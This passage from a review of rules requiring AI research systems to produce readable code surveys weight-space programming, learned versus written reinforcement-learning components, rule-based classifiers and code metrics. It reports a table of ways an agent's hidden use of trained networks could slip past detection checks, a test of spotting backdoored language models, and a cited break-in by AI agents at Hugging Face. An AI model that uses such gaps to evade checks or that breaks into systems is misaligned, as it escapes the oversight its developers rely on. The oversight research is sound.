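Another approach is to watch what the code does when it runs. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) does this in a benchmark of how well language models work with weights they are not allowed to train. Its software traces individual operations on the weights and looks for the sequence that makes up a forward pass, which is one run of a network from input to output. A limit on total arithmetic could not reveal whether an agent was secretly running a network, because permitted kinds of matrix analysis often use more arithmetic than a forward pass. The software gives suspicious benchmark runs a score of zero until a person reviews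 them. It did this to 39 of 312 runs, and nobody had reviewed any of the 39 when the results were published.

| Test | What it would wrongly forbid | What it would wrongly admit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept source files only | A readable table stored as a data file | The pasted network |
| At most 1,000 numeric constants | Long tables copied from a reliable source | Small trained networks; weights stored as text |
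| No loading of files | A filter that reads its blocklist from a file | Weights pasted into the program |
| No calls to other models | A model that sorts free text for people to check | A table of a model's recorded answers |
| Cap on compressed size | Long programs in plain style | Small trained networks |
| Trace the code as it runs | Matrix arithmetic with an innocent purpose | Lookup tables and tuned thresholds |
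| A written reason for every constant | Settings that work for no known reason | Reasons invented afterwards |

Reviewers can use automatic tests to decide which files to look at first, and a ban on loading saved weights takes little enough effort to be worth having. None of the tests measures whether a person can understand the result.

### Language models that write weights

Most of these tests treat large blocks of numbers as unreadable. That assumption became less safe on 2 November 2026, when Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model can read and write a network's weights directly. In this method, which they call weight-space programming, the language model works out what each part of the network should compute and sets the weights accordingly, without gradients or a training loop.

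*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote complete Breakout networks in a single reply, without tools and without seeing a game played. Over 1,000 games, the written Breakout network averaged 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network that PPO had trained for 500 million steps. The trained networks did better in two other games, narrowly in Asterix (55.2 against 53.2) and clearly in Seaquest (88.9 against 53.1). The Breakout comparison probably overstates the written network's advantage, since Goworek and colleagues point to a tuned version of PPO that reportedly scored 679, though perhaps under different conditions.

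Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also asked for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, which exist nowhere else. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515, while its network for the standard game scored almost nothing on them. The model was therefore not reproducing a network from its training data.

Astra's Breakout network has the same shape as the pasted one, with 20,486 numbers in each, but nobody trained it, so judged by its origin it is not a learned component. It would be allowed under a ban on trained weights but not under a ban on all weights.

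### Reading a written network back into Python

The written network is much easier to understand than a trained one. Only 815 of its numbers are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The weights into this layer are mostly in the hundreds, so its units behave like on/off switches. The network does not use the bricks.

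To check this account, Goworek and colleagues asked two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the network into Python independently. Both received the weights and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with code, but they could not run the network or simulate the game. Astra took about four minutes and Opus about six. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions, and over 1,000 games they averaged 502.9 points, the same as the network.

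The two models also translated bad networks, which scored only 14 points and 1 point, into programs that reproduced the networks' mistakes. This matters for oversight because a reviewer needs to see what a network does, including what its author got wrong. Getting readable code out of a trained network is a different and harder problem.

The project was a three-day sprint, and the limits on what the models could do were mostly instructions. Another agent later checked for breaches and found none.

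### Programs in network form

Breakout is a famous game with a simple strategy, so Lehmann tested the idea on 20 unpublished families of games. Each game takes place on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player may have to plan a route through a maze, match colours within a budget or remember a hidden state. A language model received the game's source code with about half of the levels removed, and had to deliver a player that could solve the missing levels. The player took one of three forms: weights for a fixed network of 57,289 numbers, a network of the model's own design, or an ordinary Python program. The model could revise its answer up to three times after seeing results on the levels it knew.

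The four strongest models solved 33–56% of the test episodes with the fixed network, 68–90% with networks of their own design, and 97–100% with Python. Python had the advantage of unlimited search, but programs under roughly the same limits on loops and arithmetic as the self-designed networks still did better than those networks, at 91% compared with 79%.

Inspection of the self-designed networks explains why they resemble programs. Of all their parameters, 93% are exactly zero, and 90% of the others are small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks contain recognisable logic. For a signal $x$ that is 0 or 1, for instance, "not $x$" becomes

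$$1 - \min(\mathrm{relu}(x), 1)$$

and "$x$ and $y$" becomes the product $xy$. Lehmann concludes that the models write programs in network form.

Another experiment tested whether the models' descriptions of their networks were true. Lehmann took five successful fixed networks, wrote down what should happen if a component the model had named stopped working, and then set that component to zero. Of 17 predictions, 14 came true. In a maze game, one model had described part of its network as a flood fill, a procedure that spreads outwards from a starting cell to find every cell it can reach. Switching that part off cut the success rate from 97% to zero.

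The pattern extends beyond games. Lehmann rebuilt 21 of 24 networks that Claude models had written, in work by Singh and colleagues, for language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. About 99% of their 252.5 million parameters were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. That still leaves roughly two million nonzero numbers across the 21 networks, far too many to read one at a time. The zeros make a network easier to analyze, but readers still need a description of how the other numbers fit together.

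Lehmann's setup may have encouraged this style, because the rules forbade fitting and search and the games all had exact solutions. The idea that language models work out a program and then translate it into weights is a hypothesis, although the Breakout network fits it well.

### A lookup table that people can read

Written models also complicate the objection to lookup tables. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three leading language models to build a system that answers multiple-choice science questions, with ten labelled examples and no training. When the models could choose the design, all three wrote plain-language facts and a script that turned each fact into a row of a table.

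One of the questions asks which adaptation helps a bird to fly. The table has a row for the sentence "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly", which gives the answer "hollow bones" a support score of 70. The best rows for the three wrong answers score between 13 and 22. A reader who disagrees with an answer can therefore find and correct the sentence behind it. When Ok and Lee removed single lines at random from two such models, each removal changed, on average, about one answer among 3,530 test questions.

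A cap of 1,000 constants would reject this table, which has 4,288 rows and 29,502 non-zero entries in Claude's first version. A ban on lookup tables would reject it too, although the table is easier to inspect than many ordinary programs. Unlike the record of 49,189 Breakout moves, the table consists of rows that a person can judge true or false without running anything.

Readability came with lower accuracy here. The best written table reached 54.4%, while a small conventionally trained language model fine-tuned on the same kind of questions reached 82.1%.

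### Handwritten digits and the meaning of "trained"

Explicit rules suit games and science facts but not handwritten digit recognition, because no short rule covers every way people write a 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier without seeing any images, and its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. A simple program that compares each image with the average image of every digit reached 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape reached 96.7%.

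Feedback changes this result considerably. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, up to 50 attempts at setting a different network's 5,994 weights. After each attempt, the model received the network's error rate and a table of the digits it had confused, both based on 10,000 images. Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on separate test images. In each run, the model began with hand-drawn templates of the digits, then used 22 to 27 of the 50 attempts to take measurements and built the final classifier from them.

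Toumbourou's rules banned fitting, regression and searching, but numbers that a model derives from measurements on 10,000 images are hard to distinguish from fitted ones. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) describes an even less clear case. A language model reads a complete data table and writes every weight of a network that predicts one column from the others. No optimiser runs and no code executes, but the numbers still come from the data. A ban on weights "produced by training" would not settle whether these networks are allowed, and a developer under deadline pressure would probably argue that they are.

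### The sceptics' case

Much of the criticism concerns the claim that language models can understand weights in general. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the MIT announcement conflates very different experiments. In some, Astra worked only from the raw numbers, while in others, including the most publicised one, it wrote Python programs to analyse the network.

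Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, looks at an experiment in which Astra named the game a trained network played. The inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each corresponded to a square on the board. Three lines of Python measure how strongly the network responds to each square, and a person can recognise most of the games at a glance from a heatmap of the results.

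Tests on new games support Goedecke. Goworek and colleagues trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it with a separate action. Astra correctly found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. An audit would need to catch details like what the hitting action does. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, describing such reading as local arithmetic combined with prior expectations.

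Larger trained networks are harder still. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each and asked which one contained a hidden instruction to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when they came at the end, which is little better than guessing. Astra never found the trigger or described the behaviour.

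The most publicised experiment involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier points out that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Barry (2026) obtained the same effect in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* with a standard optimisation method that changed an eighth as many weights and took a couple of minutes, compared with about eight hours for Astra.

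The Qwen edit is still relevant to a code-only rule because a reviewer can understand and test it without understanding the model, much as with a diff to a training recipe. The edit altered 131,072 numbers, but one sentence is enough to describe it. It involves finding the direction in which the model's internal signals shift when it loops, then subtracting that direction from the output of two layers.

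Maier also complained that nobody had compared the written game networks with the same strategy in ordinary code. The later studies made closely related comparisons, and the code performed better. In Lehmann's games, Python players solved more levels than the networks and took 0.8 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, compared with about 36 milliseconds for the networks.

WeightBench tests the models more broadly, with 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters, each scored from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 at writing networks from scratch, 0.74 at reading them, 0.40 at repairing them and 0.21 at compressing them. It scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, at judging whether a requested edit was possible. These scores are lower bounds because some runs were not reviewed. The results suggest that written weights are practical for small controllers, but that useful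 language models still depend on training.

### What the rule should ask for

Format does not determine whether a program is readable. A person with a page of notes can understand Astra's Breakout network, which consists of weights, but nobody can understand the pasted PPO network, even though it is a valid Python file. A definition based on format gets both wrong. A definition based on origin does better, but it would accept the table of recorded moves unless it also excluded anything copied from a trained network's behaviour.

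A more useful requirement would apply to every large block of constants, whatever the file type. The research system would have to state where the numbers came from, what the block does, and what should happen if someone removes or changes part of it. Reviewers would test a sample of those predictions, as Lehmann did with the flood fill. The system could give a false reason, but it would also have to predict correctly what happens when a reviewer switches the component off. For the PPO network, it could predict little more than that the score would probably fall.

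This requirement would rule out some harmless settings. For example, a step size of 0.0006 often has no justification except that it worked. The rule would therefore need to allow a limited number of tuned settings, each with a name and a record of the values tried.

The case for an exception is weaker for written networks, even readable ones. If a model can write a strategy as weights, it can usually write it as a program, and in Lehmann's games the program was better and faster. The main hoped-for advantage of a written network is that training can improve it further. In Lehmann's tests, standard PPO reduced the success rate of written networks from 50% to 1%. Oksanen, however, considers the written tractor controllers a good starting point for training. Once an optimiser has changed the weights, the author's description may no longer be true, and reviewers would have to treat the network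 as a learned component.

Toumbourou's digit classifier would remain a borderline case. Its author can explain what each detector looks for, but many of the values depend on measurements from 10,000 images. The safest course is to count those values as fitted and require the measurements along with the weights, so a reviewer can at least recompute the values.

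## Estimating how much performance the rule costs

A developer who adopts a definition like this gives up some options. Suppose that $B$ is the score of the best opaque component a research system would have found, and $C$ is the score of the best readable one. The price of the rule is then

$$\max(0,\ B - C)$$

The rule never improves performance, because a developer without it could still choose readable code whenever it scored higher. The loss can easily be zero, since searches stop long before they find the best possible code or learned component.

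The mildest version of the rule barely reduces performance, because program searches and coding agents already deliver their changes as readable code. At YouTube, writing short diffs even made the agents more reliable. The main drawback is the time the rule takes from people.

The stricter version can reduce performance more because it bans learned components from the recipe even when they outperform every known formula. The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have tried networks and formulas in the same roles.

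### Four components and five ways to find them

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, studied meta-learning, which means searching automatically for a part of the learning procedure instead of designing it by hand. An outer search adjusts the part, and inner training runs show how well agents learn with it. They chose four components:

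- LPO is a term in the loss that discourages the agent from changing its behaviour too much in one update. It depends on only two quantities.
- "No Features" is a simple optimiser. It has eight inputs for each weight: the weight's value, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients.
- OPEN is an optimiser with 20 inputs. The additions include how far training has progressed, how deep in the network the weight sits, and whether the neuron it feeds has stopped responding. The researchers tested OPEN with and without a memory of earlier steps.
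- LPG is a complete rule for updating an agent's behaviour. It has 19 inputs, a memory and about 200,000 weights, compared with about 1,000 for OPEN.

The baseline for each component is a neural network trained for the job, which Goldie and colleagues call black-box learning. For most components they trained it with evolution strategies. This method makes $N$ randomly altered copies of the network's weights $\varphi$, trains agents with each copy, and moves $\varphi$ towards the alterations that worked:

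$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \frac{\kappa}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\varphi + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ is the size of the alteration, $F$ is the reward the agents end up collecting, and $\kappa$ is a step size. The population was 64.

Two of the other methods train a new network to imitate the baseline network, one at the same size and one with layers half as wide. Symbolic distillation fits a short formula to the baseline network's outputs. In the remaining method, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025) reads a hand-written starting program and the scores of its earlier attempts, then proposes another program. Only symbolic distillation and the language model method produce something that the stricter rule would accept.

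The outer search for LPO and the optimisers without memory used either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The researchers then tested the results on ten environments, including three more robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game. They recorded the agents' reward on the training tasks and new tasks, how much experience the search used, and how long it took. They also rated interpretability by their own judgement, without testing readers. Each final score comes from 16 training runs, but they ran only one outer search for each component, so some differences between methods may be due to luck.

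### Results for each component

With the LPO loss term, the language model's programs did significantly worse than the networks on the training tasks and better than all of them on new tasks. One of these programs shows why. Let $r$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let $A$ measure how much better the action turned out than expected. The program's penalty is

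$$D = \begin{cases} |A|\,(\ln r - \epsilon)^2 & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and } \ln r > \epsilon \\ |A|\,(\ln r + \epsilon)^2 & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and } \ln r < -\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This closely resembles PPO, the hand-written algorithm the search started from. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, both penalties are zero when an action becomes 10% more likely. When an action becomes twice as likely and $A = 1$, PPO's penalty is 0.8 and the new one is about 0.24. A method that works on many tasks will probably still do so after a small change, whereas the networks had adapted to their training tasks.

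The language model won on both training tasks and new tasks with the simple optimiser. The search on Ant started from the plain update $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$ and arrived at

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,s\,(g + m), \qquad m = 0.7\,m_{0.5} + 0.3\,m_{0.999}$$

where $m_{0.5}$ is a running average over the last few gradients and $m_{0.999}$ is one over about a thousand. The factor $s$ is 1.05 when $g$ and $m$ have the same sign and 0.95 otherwise. If the gradient stays constant, $m$ equals $g$ and the step is 2.1 times the plain one. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the terms partly cancel and the step shrinks.

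The program's win is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tuned its step size $\eta$ separately for each environment, including the test environments. The tuned values ranged from 0.00025 for pole balancing to 1.17 for Space Invaders. The learned network had no such tuning, and on Ant it failed to learn a useful rule.

OPEN without memory gave the opposite result. The language model's programs and the distilled formulas both failed badly, while the network worked. Even with descriptions of all the inputs, o3-mini could not use the extra ones properly, and many of its proposals crashed. Symbolic distillation produced formulas that were nearly constant. After simplification, the formula from Ant gives an update of roughly

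$$-0.00041 - 0.00014\,\tanh\!\left(e^{|\ell|}\right) n$$

where $n$ is random noise and $\ell$ is the logarithm of the size of an average past gradient. Nothing in the formula depends on the direction of the gradient, so on average it pushes every weight the same way, whatever the data. A reviewer could reject this optimiser without running it, which is a real advantage of code, but the developer would still have no replacement for the network.

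The version of OPEN with memory has the same inputs, but here the language model's program beat the network on new tasks. The search started from Adam, a hand-written optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the usual size of its gradients. The best program was very close to Adam and used only one of the extra inputs, depth in the network. Later attempts to use more of them made it much worse. The large number of inputs alone did not prevent the program from doing well, because a good known rule could work without most of them. Again, the program had a step size tuned for each environment.

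For LPG, the researchers did not try the language model because they knew of no suitable program for it to start from.

| Component | Inputs | Memory | Code on the training tasks | Code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO loss term | 7, all computed from 2 quantities | No | Worse than the network | Best |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | No | Best, with a tuned step size | Best, with a tuned step size |
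| OPEN | 20 | No | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN | 20 | Yes | Close to Adam | Better than the network |
| LPG | 19 | Yes | No starting program | No starting program |

In their overall ratings, Goldie and colleagues ranked black-box learning best for scaling up to complicated components, but rated it hard to interpret, slow to train and run, and in need of a lot of experience. Copying the learned component into a network of the same size needs no new experience and scales well, but is equally slow and opaque. A half-size copy got the same ratings, except that its speed is medium. Symbolic distillation also needs no new experience and produces formulas that run fast, but its search is medium to slow, its interpretability is medium and it scales badly. They rated the language model's programs as easy to interpret, fast to find and run, and in need of little experience, with medium scaling.

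The two readable methods differ in interpretability partly because symbolic distillation fills its formulas with constants nobody can explain, such as 0.87 and −0.28, while the language model names its variables and explains its proposals. The language model method also needed less compute and tended to perform better. Goldie and colleagues recommend it over symbolic distillation in almost every case where a starting program exists.

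### Would a stronger language model close the gap?

The failure on OPEN without memory may have more to do with o3-mini than with code. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, and newer ones write crashing programs less often.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides some later evidence. It uses an unnamed language model to rewrite five parts of a complete reinforcement learning algorithm: how it processes observations, sets learning targets, measures prediction errors, adjusts behaviour and explores. The search first changes one part at a time, then allows joint changes. Each candidate gets a short training run, and only the best advance to longer ones. Training all 230 candidates in full would have taken about 1,330 GPU hours per search, compared with about 87 for this staged approach.

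The evolved programs scored higher than their starting programs on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32% to 84% for the three algorithms. Much of this gain reflects weak starting programs, and using a good known program often helped more than the search did. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the search raised the score of the researchers' own implementation from 5,094 to 9,054, but a public implementation scored 11,002 without any search. When Li and colleagues started from strong public programs instead, all nine results still improved, but the median gain was only 2.6%.

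One of these cases shows how readability can help performance. On Ant, the search had gained only 1.4%. The researchers read the resulting program and saw that three of its five parts were unchanged and that it lacked an improvement found in almost all the other winners. They concluded that the search had not explored enough, restarted it from a stronger program, and gained 27.3%. They could not have determined from the score alone whether the search was weak or the task was hard.

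The results are noisy because most scores average only three training runs. On one task in which a robot arm picks up an object, the same program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. More importantly for a code-only rule, the comparison was with hand-written algorithms, not rules stored in networks. It shows that language models can now improve programs with several interacting parts, but not whether they could match a network on OPEN's 20 inputs. A direct test would repeat that experiment with a 2026 model. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (2026) may already provide a suitable benchmark. It reports results separately for the tasks used in discovery and for held-out tasks.

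### Lion and VeLO

Researchers had pursued readable and opaque optimisers separately before anyone compared them closely. In 2023, Chen and colleagues published Lion, an optimiser that an evolutionary search had found as a short program. Its whole update is

$$u = \mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2) g$$

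Here $m$ is a running average of past gradients, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly the influence of older gradients fades. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount $\eta$, and only the direction depends on the gradients. Lion stores one running average per weight, compared with Adam's two.

According to Goldie and colleagues, the search evaluated 30,000 functions in a single run, even though it started from hand-written optimisers. This much computation is manageable when a short training run can score each function, but reinforcement learning also has to simulate an environment, so Goldie and colleagues left direct evolution of formulas out of their experiments. Language models reduce the computation needed because they propose sensible programs more often than random edits do.

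VeLO, which Metz and colleagues published in 2022, took the opposite approach. It is a neural network that takes gradients and other training statistics as input and outputs the change to each weight. Training it took thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's specialised AI chips). It was appealing because users would no longer have to tune a step size for each job. But when Rezk and colleagues retested VeLO in 2023, it did not reliably beat hand-written optimisers.

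Neither optimiser has displaced Adam. Even the 2026 experiments described below, which test learning rules stored in networks, use Adam to apply those rules' updates. Banning learned optimisers would therefore have lost most developers little performance so far. Lion's history does not prove that short formulas are better, though. Chen and colleagues had suggested that symbolic formulas should generalise better than networks, but Goldie and colleagues found that distilling a network into a formula rarely improved performance.

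### A learning rule stored in a network

The strongest case against the stricter rule is DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning algorithm from Google DeepMind. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written loss with a neural network that takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The same network trains many agents, each in its own environment, and the outer search then adjusts the network so that the agents perform better.

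In simplified form, an agent with weights $w$ makes an update using a loss $L_\varphi$, which depends on the rule's own weights $\varphi$. The outer search then changes $\varphi$ to raise the reward $J$ that the updated agent collects:

$$w' = w - \eta\,\nabla_w L_\varphi(w), \qquad \varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \kappa\,\nabla_\varphi J(w')$$

The right-hand step requires working out how a small change to $\varphi$ would have changed $w'$ and, in turn, the reward. Agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance, so the search can give them any meaning that helps learning.

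Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on the 57 standard Atari games. It performed well on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30, without further adjustment. They then added those collections to the training set to obtain Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set. They report that DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. The rule also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it, and improved as they added more varied environments.

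Here an opaque rule transferred to games with very different inputs and actions, which seriously challenges the idea that readable rules transfer better. The difference from LPO may come from the breadth of training, since a rule that has to work in 103 environments has less chance to adapt to the peculiarities of one.

The rule is partly understood. Oh and colleagues found that some of the extra predictions signal upcoming large rewards or changes in how varied the agent's actions will be. This gives some idea of what the network detects, but it is far from a formula that someone could check or write down.

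Outside tests gave more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-written algorithm from 2015, on six small tasks. DQN had the higher average on four of them, including 188 against 94 on a lunar landing task and 9.2 against 1.6 on Breakout. Disco103 had the higher average on the other two, with 874 against 409 on Qbert and 441 against 389 on Seaquest. Disco103 was designed for very different conditions, since the agents in these tests were small, read the game's memory instead of its screen, and trained for only 4 million decisions. For small tasks like these, banning Disco103 would often not reduce performance.

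Discovering an opaque rule also takes a lot of computing. Gaspard notes that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. Gaspard's own rule took about 616 GPU-hours to learn from 16 randomly generated games. Agents using this rule did better on average than agents using an untrained rule on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. A research group with a modest budget may have no competitive black-box rule to give up.

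Training length can also reverse the ranking. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on tasks in which several agents must cooperate, although it had been discovered with agents learning alone. They compared it with MAPPO, a hand-written version of PPO for several agents. In a navigation task, MAPPO led after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 led after about a million.

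Luo and Li also trained agents to cook together in a cramped kitchen. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with and only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and got in each other's way less than half as often. The systems also differed in network size and in how they reused past experience, so the learned rule may not account for the whole difference. Still, developers who tested only short runs with familiar partners would have underestimated how much performance they would lose by banning the learned rule.

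### Classifiers that a language model writes as rules

The stricter version also bans learned classifiers, such as those that sorted Olmo 3's web pages. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) tests how well a language model can write the rules for a classifier. Their system, CLIPPER, shows the model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule in Python. It then gives more weight to the examples that the existing rules get wrong and asks for another rule. The finished classifier runs without any language model.

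Each rule has a vote whose strength depends on its record. If $p$ is the total weight of the positive examples that the rule matches and $q$ is the total weight of the negative ones, the strength is approximately

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

A rule with $p = 0.20$ and $q = 0.05$ gets a vote of about 0.69. The classifier adds up the votes of the matching rules and a default vote, and the sign of the total decides the answer. A reader can see which rules contributed to a decision and by how much. The typical classifier for tables of data contained 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the settings.

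On seven such datasets, with 1,200 training examples each, the best version of CLIPPER got 21.7% of test cases wrong, compared with 22.0% for SLIPPER, the conventional rule-learning algorithm it builds on. With 2,000 examples, SLIPPER was slightly better. CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on five collections of text, where its error rate with 750 examples was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER. SLIPPER can only check whether a word occurs, while CLIPPER can write patterns that account for word order and numbers.

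Much of the advantage comes from the language model's prior knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the tables' column and category names with meaningless labels, CLIPPER's error rate rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Six language models, from a small open one to Anthropic's Sonnet 5, scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other, so on this kind of task a stronger model would only slightly reduce the performance lost to the rule.

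Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with other readable methods, not with the best neural networks, so their results do not directly measure how much the rule reduces performance. CLIPPER misjudged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative about a quarter of the time. Trained language models make far fewer mistakes on this kind of text, so the reduction is probably substantial there. It may be small for tables with a few meaningful columns.

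People sometimes prefer rules even when a model is available. Kumar and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The investigators used simple text patterns to sort the agents' messages. Kumar and colleagues argue that using AI agents for the sorting would have been undesirable, because such agents had elsewhere described the attackers' reasoning too charitably.

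### When the price is low and when it is high

The number of inputs affects how much performance the rule sacrifices because it determines how many formulas a search has to consider. A formula with six places for inputs can be filled in $8^6 \approx 262{,}000$ ways with the simple optimiser's eight inputs, and in 64 million ways with OPEN's 20. Memory adds more variables because the formula may need old values of every input. Goldie and colleagues estimated that keeping the last 20 steps would require more than 380 variables, which raises the count to about $3 \times 10^{15}$. A language model does not search blindly, but it needs information about what the inputs mean and how to combine them. Training can adjust how a network uses all its inputs at once, without anyone needing a theory about them.

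A good starting program also reduces the performance lost by requiring readable code, because it contains the results of human research. Even a failed search leaves the developer with a working program. The loss is greatest where people have no such program, as with LPG. It is also large where no compact rule is likely to exist, as with handwritten digits.

The performance lost by requiring readable code also depends on whether the new component will face familiar or unfamiliar tasks. The readable version of LPO did worse than the network on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. A company that repeatedly trains one kind of model may care mostly about familiar tasks. But each new model is usually larger than the last, and a component tuned on small models may not work as well on larger ones. A readable formula is safer in that case only if its author wrote it in a way that also works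 for larger models.

Li and colleagues show what this involves. They ran four evolved programs on eight tasks each that the programs had not evolved on. Three beat the standard algorithm on six or seven of the eight, but the fourth did so on only two. The weak program changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, which suited the task it came from. One of the good ones used the fraction of training completed, so it adapted to any length of run. A reviewer can spot this difference in the code:

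```
if step > 300_000:            # tied to one length of run
if step / total_steps > 0.3:  # works for any length
```

With a rule stored in a network, a developer would normally discover such a dependence only by training agents for different lengths of time.

### The price for language models

How much performance language model developers would lose under the stricter version depends on which learned components they use today. Learned optimisers are rare, so banning them would make little difference at present. Replacing the classifiers that filter training data would reduce performance more. CLIPPER could sort bank customers' questions into five types with an error rate of 8.0% after seeing 200 examples. When it had to choose among 55 medical calculators after reading a patient's notes, it was right less than 30% of the time, although the notes may not always contain enough information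 to identify the right one. Rules might handle some of Olmo 3's 24 topics well and others badly.

Of the learned components, giving up reward models would probably reduce performance the most, because nobody has a compact rule for whether an answer is kind, clear or helpful. A developer limited to written graders would have to train mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and the model would probably be worse at everything else. None of the experiments described here measures this loss, which could shrink if language models learn to write much better graders.

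The strictest version of the rule, which bans weights from the finished system, reduces performance far more. Generated programs can play chess or run a controller, but the readable table of science facts was much less accurate than a small trained model. No readable program comes close to a large language model at conversation or general coding, so products that do these things would lose nearly all of their performance.

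The performance lost by requiring readable code will change as both kinds of search improve. DiscoRL got better with more environments and more computing, so developers with large budgets have reason to expect stronger opaque rules. Language models are also becoming better programmers, which should reduce the number of cases like OPEN where readable code fails. To measure the current loss for a particular component, a rule-writer could ask the developer to test readable and opaque versions on the same unseen tasks, with the same allowance for tuning and training runs long enough for the ranking to settle.

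## Measuring whether people understand a program

A developer who gives up performance for readable code will want to know whether people understand it. Testing readers takes time, so many software teams rely on metrics that a tool can compute from the code alone. These metrics have uses, but experiments with people give little reason to treat them as measures of comprehension.

### Four measures of one short function

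The following function could belong to the part of a training recipe that filters web pages:

```
def keep(pages, limit):
    kept = []
    for page in pages:
        if len(page) > limit:
            if page not in kept:
                kept.append(page)
    return kept
```

It goes through a list of pages and keeps every page that is longer than the limit, unless it has already kept an identical one.

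The simplest measure is the number of lines, and this function has seven. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of decision points plus one. A decision point is a place where the program can continue in two ways. This function has three (the loop and the two `if` statements), so its cyclomatic complexity is 4.

Maurice Halstead's measures, from the 1970s, treat a program as a string of operators, which do something, and operands, which they act on. Suppose that a program contains $N_1$ operators, $n_1$ of them different, and $N_2$ operands, $n_2$ of them different. Its volume $V$, difficulty $D$ and effort $E$ are

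$$V = (N_1 + N_2)\log_2(n_1 + n_2), \qquad D = \frac{n_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{n_2}, \qquad E = D \times V$$

The volume is the number of bits needed to write the program if every distinct operator and operand had a code of the same length. The difficulty rises when a program uses many kinds of operator or reuses the same operands. Tools differ in what they count as an operator. If keywords, symbols and function calls count as operators, and variables and constants as operands, the body of `keep` has 9 operators (8 distinct) and 11 operands (5 distinct). Its volume is then $20 \log_2 13 \approx 74$, its difficulty is $4 \times 2.2 = 8.8$, and its effort is about 651.

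SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to reflect how hard code is to understand. Every loop or condition adds one point, plus another point for each loop or condition around it. In `keep`, the loop adds 1, the outer `if` adds 2 and the inner `if` adds 3, for a total of 6. Merging the two conditions with `and` would lower the cognitive complexity to 4 without changing what the function does, because the loop still adds 1, the merged `if` adds 2 and the `and` adds 1. The cyclomatic complexity would stay at 4 in tools that count `and` as a decision point.

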